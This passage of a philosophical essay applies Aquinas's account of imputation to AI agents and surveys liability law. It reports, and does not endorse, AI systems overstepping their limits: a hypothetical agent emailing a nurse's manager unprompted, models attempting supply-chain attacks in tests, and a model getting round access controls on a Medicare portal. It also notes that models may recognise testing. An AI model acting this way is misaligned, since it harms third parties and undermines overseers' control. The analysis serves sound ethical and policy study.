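Waiting for a stimulus doesn't make the hospital's agent like a thrown stone, which contributes nothing to its own movement. The agent does nothing until an email arrives, but the sheep also runs only when the wolf appears, and Marta started thinking about Bristol only because of the offer.

Calì says a machine doesn't decide which activities it performs. That is true of the hospital's agent, since the hospital assigned it the emails. A nurse on a shift doesn't decide most of her tasks either, but unlike the agent, she took the job for reasons of her own and could leave it. An agent that took up or abandoned a task for reasons nobody had given it would be evidence against Calì, though Aquinas would still ask whether the agent wanted anything.

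Tabaczek points out that Thomists can use "appetite" for any inclination towards what suits a thing's nature, even if the thing knows nothing. An AI system might have an appetite in that sense, as might a stone that tends to fall. The will, however, is an appetite that follows understanding, and Tabaczek thinks that people are the only material things with an ultimate end that they consciously discover and freely choose. He describes the goals of AI systems as "teleonomy", a biologist's term for behaviour that is goal-directed because of a program.

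The term doesn't mark the boundary Tabaczek needs. He notes that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who favoured the term, thought an organism's purposive behaviour, so far as its genes explain it, is no more or less purposive than a programmed computer's. The difference between Marta and the program has to come from Tabaczek's view of her soul.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gives a reason that doesn't depend on souls. In a passage that Calì quotes, he says that moral values are naturally grounded in the chemistry of suffering and pleasure. Engineers could build artificial systems to operate according to moral values, he says, but the systems wouldn't contain that grounding and couldn't construct the values on their own. If he is right, the hospital's agent pursues Marta's welfare only in the sense that its outputs tend to promote it.

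Preference experiments can't easily confirm or refute this, because they measure what a system picks and how consistently, and a thermostat also holds its set temperature consistently. An agent that gave up one goal for another when they conflicted would look more like something that pursues its goals for the sake of a further end. But a scoring rule with two terms would behave the same way, so the behaviour wouldn't show that the agent wanted anything for its own sake.

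### The functionalist reply

A functionalist thinks this last doubt rests on too strict a standard. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. On this view, if something in the program plays the role of wanting Marta to do well, the program wants her to do well, and there is no further fact to discover.

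Porter applies this to free will. On Porter's definition, a system has free will to the extent that it deliberates, keeps its decisions consistent with its values, adjusts them in response to reasons, and detects and resolves conflicts between them. Porter attributes only limited forms of free will to current models.

The reply is fairly strong because it applies the same standard to Marta and the program. We infer from what Marta says and does that she compares, reconsiders and wants things. A critic who accepts this kind of evidence for her but rejects it for the program needs another reason to treat them differently.

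But the argument depends heavily on its definitions. Porter says that a model detecting a conflict between its decisions experiences psychological discomfort, which motivates it to restore consistency. If "discomfort" means only a state that leads to the removal of inconsistencies, software that finds a nurse booked on two wards at once and corrects the rota has it too. If it means more, changes in a model's answers don't show that the model has it.

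Larrey describes a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle in which surgeons replace the damaged parts of a patient's brain, one after another, with silicon implants that do exactly what the old parts did, until none of the biological brain remains. A functionalist expects the patient to go on thinking. Searle says she would only if the silicon had the brain's power to cause thought, and that shuffling symbols isn't enough to guarantee this. Aquinas holds neither view, since he doesn't think a brain of any material could produce understanding.

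This is why a Thomist can accept nearly everything a functionalist reports. Tabaczek imagines a medical system that predicts how a patient will respond to treatment and makes good judgments about therapy. He is willing to credit it with "machine-based" prudence, but not with prudence in the proper sense, which requires some grasp of human nature and its ultimate end. He and Porter could agree about every output of such a system and still disagree about whether it had made a judgment.

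### No evidence of judgment, or no possibility of it?

People who deny that AI agents judge freely may mean either that nobody has shown that the agents do or that no material system could. These claims need different support.

New evidence could overturn the claim that nobody has shown it. The same is true of Calì's point about explanation, since he mentions research that aims to let algorithms give at least some idea of why they acted as they did, and of the experiments on hints and injected concepts. The claim seems right at present, but the experiments so far give little reason to expect it to stay right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that introspective abilities may develop as models improve in other ways.

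The claim that free judgment is impossible in a material system rests on two premises: that free judgment requires a grasp of the good in general or a complete return of the mind on itself, and that nothing can do either through a material organ. Tabaczek states the conclusion directly when he says that the human soul and its powers can't develop from a purely material base. Ramelow's arguments for the second premise, and the difficulties with them, apply here unchanged. No experiment on a language model tests that premise, because a Thomist already expects any success by the model to have another explanation.

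If passing every test wouldn't be evidence that a machine judges, then failing some of them can't be strong evidence that it doesn't. Thomists who hold the impossibility claim therefore shouldn't put much weight on the failures of current models. Larrey seems to see this. He describes how a poker program beat four leading professionals in 2017, bluffing successfully without knowing their cards. He thinks that people have a direct contact with reality that machines lack, but he leaves open whether this will keep giving them an advantage.

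One can also hold that matter can judge but computers can't. Tabaczek notes that philosophers who identify the mind with biological processes in the brain would probably reject human-like AI as well. They think Marta's judgment is entirely physical, but that only living brains, or perhaps things very like them, can judge. Since they think silicon is the obstacle, they would have to say which property of neurons it lacks.

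None of these Christian authors thinks an AI agent might judge freely, although Tabaczek allows it machine-based analogues of the virtues. A Christian who accepts the premise of immateriality could still leave the question open. On that premise an intellect can't arise from matter, but Aquinas thinks human intellects don't arise that way either, because God creates each human soul directly. Someone could accept both claims and still wonder whether God might give an intellect to something people had made. Tabaczek would probably answer that a soul needs suitably organized living matter, which a computer isn't. But a Christian who thought God might do this would have to ask how anyone could tell whether he had, and would need the tests of comparison, self-report and preference after all.

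## To whom should the acts of AI agents be imputed?

Nobody has shown that an AI agent judges freely, so on Aquinas's account we have no good reason to praise or blame one. Agents can still harm people. Suppose Dan, a recruitment officer at the hospital in Bristol, tells its program to settle the open job offers by Friday. The program reads Marta's request for another week and, without being told to, emails her ward manager in Leeds to find out how likely she is to come. Marta hadn't mentioned Bristol to anyone at work, and her manager now gives someone else the promotion Marta had been expecting.

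A software company developed the model, the hospital deployed it by connecting it to a mail account, and Dan used it. What Aquinas wrote about absent-minded people, negligent sailors, dangerous animals and tools covers most of Marta's complaint, though he wrote nothing about machines like this.

### Aquinas's rules and his examples

Aquinas separates human acts from other things that people do. In CCEL's *Whether it belongs to man to act for an end?*, he calls an act "human" only if the person is master of it through reason and will. A man who scratches his beard while intent on something else hasn't deliberated, so Aquinas calls this an act "of a man", not a human act. If Dan approved forty drafts while talking on the phone, his clicks would be much like the beard-scratching.

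Aquinas says in *Of The Consequences Of Human Actions* that to praise or blame someone is to impute to him the goodness or malice of his act, and that we can do this when the act is in his power. In reply to an objection, he says that nobody blames nature when it goes wrong, as when it produces monsters, because the action of natural agents is determinate and they have no power over it. The program's email to Leeds seems to have gone wrong in the same way. Sampling wouldn't change that, since a random draw gives the program no power over the result.

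The same text makes a distinction that applies well to engineers. A craftsman who tries to make a good thing but makes a bad one deserves blame as a craftsman, while one who deliberately makes a bad thing that deceives someone deserves blame as a man.

Aquinas also imputes some failures to act. In CCEL's *Whether there can be voluntariness without any act?*, his example is a ship that sinks because the helmsman stopped steering. We impute the sinking to the helmsman only if he could have steered and ought to have done so. If he wasn't able to, or nobody had entrusted the helm to him, the sinking isn't imputed to him, even if his presence would have prevented it. Aquinas adds that not thinking about something, when it is time to think about it, can itself be voluntary. So if checking the drafts was Dan's job, he can't excuse his forty clicks by saying that his mind was elsewhere.

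Aquinas first asks whether the person foresaw the effects of an act. Someone who foresees that many evils may follow from what he does, and does it anyway, has a worse will. Unforeseen effects make an act worse only if they follow from its nature and "in the majority of cases". Effects that follow by accident and seldom do not make it worse. If a man gives alms to a beggar who then uses the money to sin, the gift is still good.

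In CCEL's *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice?*, Aquinas also discusses a harder example from Exodus. An ox has gored people before, and the neighbours have warned its owner, but he doesn't pen it in and it kills someone. Biblical law puts both the ox and the owner to death. Aquinas defends the owner's penalty by arguing that the victim's death follows from the nature of the cause and that the owner presumably foresaw it.

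Aquinas explains how tools act in his discussion of the sacraments, CCEL's *Whether the sacraments are the cause of grace?*. A principal cause works by its own power, as fire heats things by its own heat. An instrumental cause works because a principal cause moves it. Cutting is an axe's own action, because it is sharp, but the axe makes a couch only because a craftsman wields it. The couch resembles the plan in the craftsman's mind, not the axe. An objector remarks that a tool's whole action belongs to its user. Aquinas doesn't dispute this for tools. He denies only that it holds for people, who move themselves by free choice even while God moves them.

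### Developer, deployer and user

The axe is a good comparison when the program does what its users had in mind. If the hospital's policy is to give applicants an extra week when the rota allows, and the program writes to Marta granting one, then the hospital has granted it, because the letter resembles the policy as the couch resembles the plan.

Neither Dan nor the hospital had anything like the email to Leeds in mind. They set the end, filling the vacancies, and the program supplied only a means to it. But Aquinas holds that choice is about means, so in this case the program settled what a person would have chosen.

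Calling the program the principal cause of the email wouldn't make the email imputable to it, since fire is also a principal cause but doesn't choose. It would mean only that no person caused the email in the way a craftsman causes a couch. People's responsibility would then lie in what they foresaw and what they failed to do.

AI agents may be more like the ox than the axe. *Treatise on Action*, a set of notes on Aquinas, describes the "imperfect voluntariness" of animals, which want things without grasping them as ends. It is doubtful that a program wants anything, as argued in the last section. But like the ox, it can do something nobody steered it towards, and do it often enough for people to notice.

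Whether Dan is to blame depends on what the program showed him. If it sent its emails without asking, he is like a sailor who was never given the helm. If it showed him the Leeds email and he approved it without reading it, his inattention was voluntary, and Marta can fairly blame him.

The hospital had more power over the outcome than he did. It could have restricted the program to writing to applicants, or had it hold every message to a new address until someone had read it. It ought to have taken some such precaution, because a recruitment office handles people's secrets. Even if nobody there foresaw an email to Leeds, the email seems to follow from the nature of the arrangement, since an agent with an unrestricted mail account and a deadline will tend to write to people who have the information it lacks.

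The developer couldn't steer the hospital's program day by day, and it knew nothing about Marta. But it could test how often its model goes beyond its instructions, train the model to do so less, and tell customers what it had found. Its engineers deserve blame as engineers if they tried to build a careful model but fell short of what competent engineers would have managed, and blame as people if they knew about the problem and hid it to win the contract.

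### What the Vatican documents add

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* reaches similar conclusions with a shorter argument. It attributes full moral causality only to personal agents, so people have to answer for what AI does. Responsibility begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and users share it because they answer for "the power they have delegated". The note also says that people set a system's goals even when nobody can reconstruct the path it took, but that they may lose some control as systems learn more independently.

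Leo XIV asks in *Magnifica Humanitas* that responsibility be "clearly defined at every stage", from designing a system to relying on it for a concrete decision. He thinks this matters more because the systems' inner workings are often opaque. By accountability he means that one can identify who must account for a decision, justify it, monitor it and, if necessary, challenge it and repair the harm. He worries especially about algorithms that select who is worthy while nobody bears responsibility for the judgment. A program that handles job applicants is a similar case.

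Aquinas's rules are for deciding, after something has happened, whom to impute it to. The two Vatican documents call for people to settle responsibility beforehand, and that changes how the helmsman rule applies. If the hospital never gave anyone the job of checking outgoing mail, then no clerk ought to have checked it, and every clerk has an excuse. The blame moves up to whoever should have assigned the job. Defining responsibility at every stage makes it easier to find the guilty person afterwards, and it also gives someone the duty to act that the helmsman rule requires.

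*Antiqua et Nova* goes beyond Aquinas in calling for regulation that keeps legal entities "accountable for the use of AI and all its consequences". Aquinas wouldn't blame anyone for a consequence that was accidental, rare and unforeseen. The two views are compatible if accountability here includes explaining what happened and paying for any harm, which an organization can owe without having done wrong.

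### When is a known failure rate "usual"?

Aquinas's phrase about the majority of cases would be easier to apply if we knew how often an agent goes wrong, which testers have begun to measure. On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. To see what a known rate would mean for a deployer, suppose a similar test found such attacks in 30% of one model's runs and 5% of another's.

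Taken literally, "the majority of cases" means more than half, so 30% falls short. On that reading, someone who deployed the model without foreseeing an attack could call the attack an accident.

This reading is too generous, because a result can follow from the nature of a thing, in the sense Aquinas needs, even if it happens on a minority of occasions. The ox in Exodus gored "yesterday and the day before", but presumably it did not gore most of the people it met. Its owner answers for the death because he knew it had a habit of goring.

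The rule about majorities also doesn't apply once a figure is published, because that rule is for unforeseen consequences. A deployer who has read that a model attacks outsiders in 30% of test runs, or even 5%, foresees that it may attack them. Aquinas says of foreseen consequences that evils "may follow", and this sets no minimum frequency. A deployer who didn't read the report could plead ignorance, but not looking can be voluntary too, and the testers have given a warning, as the neighbours did to the ox's owner.

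We also have to ask what counts as a case. The hospital decides once to put its program to work, and that decision has consequences over thousands of tasks. The chance of at least one unwanted act grows quickly with the number of tasks. The following figures assume that every run carries the same risk and that the runs don't affect each other.

| Chance per run | At least once in 10 runs | At least once in 1,000 runs |
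|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 0.063% | 0.6% | 47% |

The first two rows use the supposed rates, but the last comes from a real test of Astra. OpenAI simulated its own internal programming tasks and reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks, or about one flag in 1,600 tasks for Astra. One of the flagged acts was taking a service credential and using it to read colleagues' messages.

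So Astra misbehaved more often than earlier models in one setting and less often than Sol in another. These results don't contradict each other, because the institute tested one kind of attack while OpenAI looked at many kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary work. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic office settings. Socket comments that such results don't show that the model will respect its limits everywhere. OpenAI warns that models may recognize when someone is testing them, which makes all these figures less reliable as forecasts.

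A deployer therefore needs the rate for its own setting. OpenAI's office tests are more relevant to a hospital that uses an agent to answer applicants, while the institute's result from a simulated cyber operation is more relevant to a security firm that gives an agent hacking tools.

If a consequence counts as usual whenever it will probably happen at least once, then almost every harm is usual for a large enough organization. A railway that runs for fifty years will almost certainly kill someone, but we don't call its managers killers, and neither would Aquinas. Later in the *Summa*, he excuses a man who kills by accident while doing something lawful and taking due care.

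A deployer who knows how often an agent causes harm therefore foresees that harm, and anyone who foresees a harm must show what he did about it. How much he must do depends on how bad the harm is, how often it happens and how easily he could prevent it. If it happens in 30% of runs, on live systems with no one watching, hardly any benefit could justify going ahead. If one task in 1,600 is flagged, a deployer who limits the agent's access and reads its logs has probably taken due care. A deployer isn't excused because each bad run depends on a random draw, since he agreed to the draw, as did the nurses who drew straws for Christmas Day.

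The institute has had to apply this standard to itself. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during one of the institute's evaluations. The institute knew of no real harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, it worked with GitHub to clean up what the agent had left and notify the people affected. It is also tightening internet access, adding live monitoring that can stop an action, and redesigning its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model holding back. Because the institute ran the agents, it was in the helmsman's position, and these are steps a helmsman can take. After this incident, it is also in the position of an owner who has been warned.

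### The Medicare portal

A real case in Australia has raised most of these questions. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was researching what Australia spends on medicines. When it met access restrictions on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, it tried other ways in. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, reports that it reached non-public areas, retrieved source code, credentials and internal file names, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records, but said that it "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

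According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's work, the model found it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

OpenAI's statement shows that, unlike a couch, the break-in matched nobody's plan, but it doesn't settle to whom the break-in should be imputed. The ox's owner hadn't authorized the goring either. Whether OpenAI should answer for the break-in, as the owner did for the goring, depends on what it knew by June about how its models behave when they meet an obstacle, and on what it had done to restrict this one. If it already had evidence that such models try to get around access controls, and still let one work on the open internet without close supervision, the intrusion was foreseeable and the company can't call it an accident. If this was the first sign of such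 behavior, the case against the company for the June break-in is weaker.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion is much easier to impute, because it doesn't raise the question of whether a machine can choose freely. OpenAI discovered the intrusion during a review in August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Antena 3 reports that the notice was a five-paragraph email to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and that the intrusion didn't come up. People at OpenAI knew about the intrusion, could have written sooner and ought to have done so.

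The email also illustrates the account of tools. According to Antena 3, OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to choose some of its wording and format, but people checked the final version and sent it. Nobody would impute the email to the program, because it matched what the staff wanted to say and they adopted it by sending it.

In early October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that he apologized and set out new internal measures. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short". He thus accepted blame for the delay, the part of the affair that people most clearly controlled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare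 breach* (2026) has since drawn on officials' emails and texts to describe delays and worries in Canberra as well.

It made sense for OpenAI to answer to parliament as well as to the agency. Aquinas says in *Of The Consequences Of Human Actions* that whoever harms one member of a community harms the whole, just as hurting a man's hand hurts the man, and so owes something to both the member and the community.

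### Does learning create a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that learn. People can fairly answer for a machine, he said, only if they can know what it will do and control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its later behaviour, even in principle, so neither can fairly answer for it. The machine can't answer for itself either. He concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

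Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, replies that machines of this kind don't act on their own. He thinks they collaborate with people who "initiate, supervise, and manage" what they do, so responsibility falls on the people. This account fits Dan's case if he reads the drafts. It fits the Medicare model less well, since whoever asked for figures on medicines wasn't managing its search for a weakness in the server. List also objects that a system with a long task and flexible responses, such as a drone that watches a coastline, can act on its own initiative.

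Aquinas has a better reply to Matthias: people don't have to predict a particular act to be responsible for it. The ox's owner couldn't have said whom it would gore or when, but it was enough that he knew what kind of thing it did. Matthias was writing about machines that go on learning while people use them, whereas a language model's weights normally stay the same after training. Engineers can therefore run the same model thousands of times and measure how often it oversteps in tests, as OpenAI did with Astra, even though they can't predict what it will do on a particular occasion.

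AI agents will sometimes behave in new ways that no test has covered. But the decision to release a poorly understood system into other people's affairs is itself an act, and it is within people's power. Aquinas blames the drunkard for what he can't help doing because he could have stopped drinking earlier. The comparison holds only if the deployer could have known that the system was dangerous, since a man who has no idea that his drink is alcoholic isn't to blame for getting drunk.

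Some harms will still be nobody's fault, because the parties took due care and something rare happened anyway. This also happens without AI, as when a tile falls from a well-kept roof.

The more troublesome remaining cases arise when knowledge is divided. The developer may know the failure rate but not that the hospital has given the program an open mail account, while the hospital knows about the account but not the rate. Neither foresaw the email to Leeds, although together they knew enough to expect it. Aquinas's rules deal with one person at a time, so they excuse both too easily. Leo's demand that people define responsibility at every stage is the right remedy, because it obliges developers to pass on what they know and deployers to ask.

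On List's account, an AI agent could have free will and still not be responsible for anything. He thinks that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thinking. He says non-human animals largely lack this capacity, even if some of them have free will. He thinks AI agents "may eventually become candidates" for responsibility. Aquinas does not need the extra condition, because a being that grasps the good as such can already ask whether what it wants is good.

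On either account, finding that AI agents have free will wouldn't release anyone else from responsibility. If the hospital had employed a careless person to do the program's job, she would have been responsible for writing to Leeds, and the hospital would still have been responsible for hiring her, training her badly and leaving her unsupervised.

### Liability in law

Courts can order someone to pay for a harm without finding him blameworthy, and Aquinas knew a similar rule. In his time, a judge whose sentence led to an execution, or a man whose blow killed someone, became "irregular", which barred him from holy orders. A man whose victim survived did not become irregular. An objector argues from this that consequences add to guilt. Aquinas answers that irregularity follows from the fact, not from the fault.

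The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would do little for someone like Marta, who lost a promotion. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement.

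Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend himself by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of her case, and the defendant can still argue that he took care or that someone else was at fault. Aquinas's rules lead to a similar result, since under them the machine's independence is a reason to ask what people foresaw and neglected, not an excuse.

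Australia is going further as a result of the Medicare case. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* reports that the government accepted all the recommendations of its review the month after the hearing. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, which is now voluntary. A new regulator will check safety controls, evaluate models independently and impose penalties. The government plans to put the legislation to parliament in 2027.

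It is also considering changes to criminal law. Edison describes two options. One is an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to a developer that didn't take reasonable measures against what its model did. The other would punish extreme breaches of safety standards. The first is almost the same as the helmsman rule, with "reasonable measures" in place of what the helmsman could and ought to do.

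The government hasn't said how much a company must have known, or how developers, deployers and users would share liability. Edison expects disputes about whether an incident came from defective design, inadequate safeguards, improper deployment or "independent model failure". If courts treat independent model failure as nobody's fault, the responsibility gap will return as a defence in criminal cases. They could avoid this by asking whether the company had evidence that its models fail in this way, and how it responded.

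### Legal standing without free choice

Some people have proposed treating advanced AI systems as legal persons, able to own money, make contracts and be defendants. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could compensate for the damage they cause. The proposal met strong opposition from researchers and lawyers, and the Commission didn't adopt it.

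People who deny that AI agents can choose can still support giving them legal standing, because legal standing is a device that people create for a purpose. Companies are legal persons, though a company has no intellect or will in Aquinas's sense. In maritime cases, English and American courts let claimants sue a ship. The ox in Exodus is put to death under the law although it couldn't have chosen otherwise, and one can think that killing it was sensible without thinking that the ox deserved it.

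The best argument for it is that victims need someone to sue. Marta may not be able to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the mail account or Dan's instructions. If the program were a defendant with a fund behind it, she could claim from the fund and leave the others to argue about their shares of the liability. An agent that buys and sells all day for several owners would also be simpler to deal with if its contracts were its own.

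List's comparison of AI systems with companies gives this some support. He thinks that both are artificial agents, and that we explain both by ascribing goals and options to them. He cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who holds that companies act freely, from reasons of their own, and are morally responsible for what they do.

A Thomist would reply that a company acts only through people who choose. When OpenAI apologized, it did so through Kwon, who knew what an apology was and could have refused. If a company does wrong, we can look for the directors who approved the plan and the staff who kept quiet. The developer, the hospital and Dan are behind the program's email to Leeds, and the law can already hold them responsible. Giving the program legal standing adds no one who could be ashamed of the email or decide to behave better.

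Making AI agents legal persons might also do harm, because a company that could set up each of its agents as a separate legal person, with little money, would have an incentive to give the riskiest work to the poorest agent. Air Canada tried something similar, without a statute to support it, after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

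Punishment is a separate problem. A fine deters a company because the people who run it care about the money, but a program contains no one who would care about losing money from its fund. Retraining a model after a bad outcome might well improve it, just as blows make an animal obey its trainer, but developers can already do that without giving the model a legal status.

Compulsory insurance would bring Marta nearly all the benefits of a fund. The law could require anyone who deploys an agent to insure against the harm it causes, just as it requires drivers to insure their cars, which are not legal persons. The insurer could pay her first and then recover the money from the party at fault. The case for standing would be stronger if there were agents that no identifiable person had deployed or could switch off, since a claimant would then have nobody else to sue. Even then, a legislature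 would have to decide who must put money into the agent's fund.
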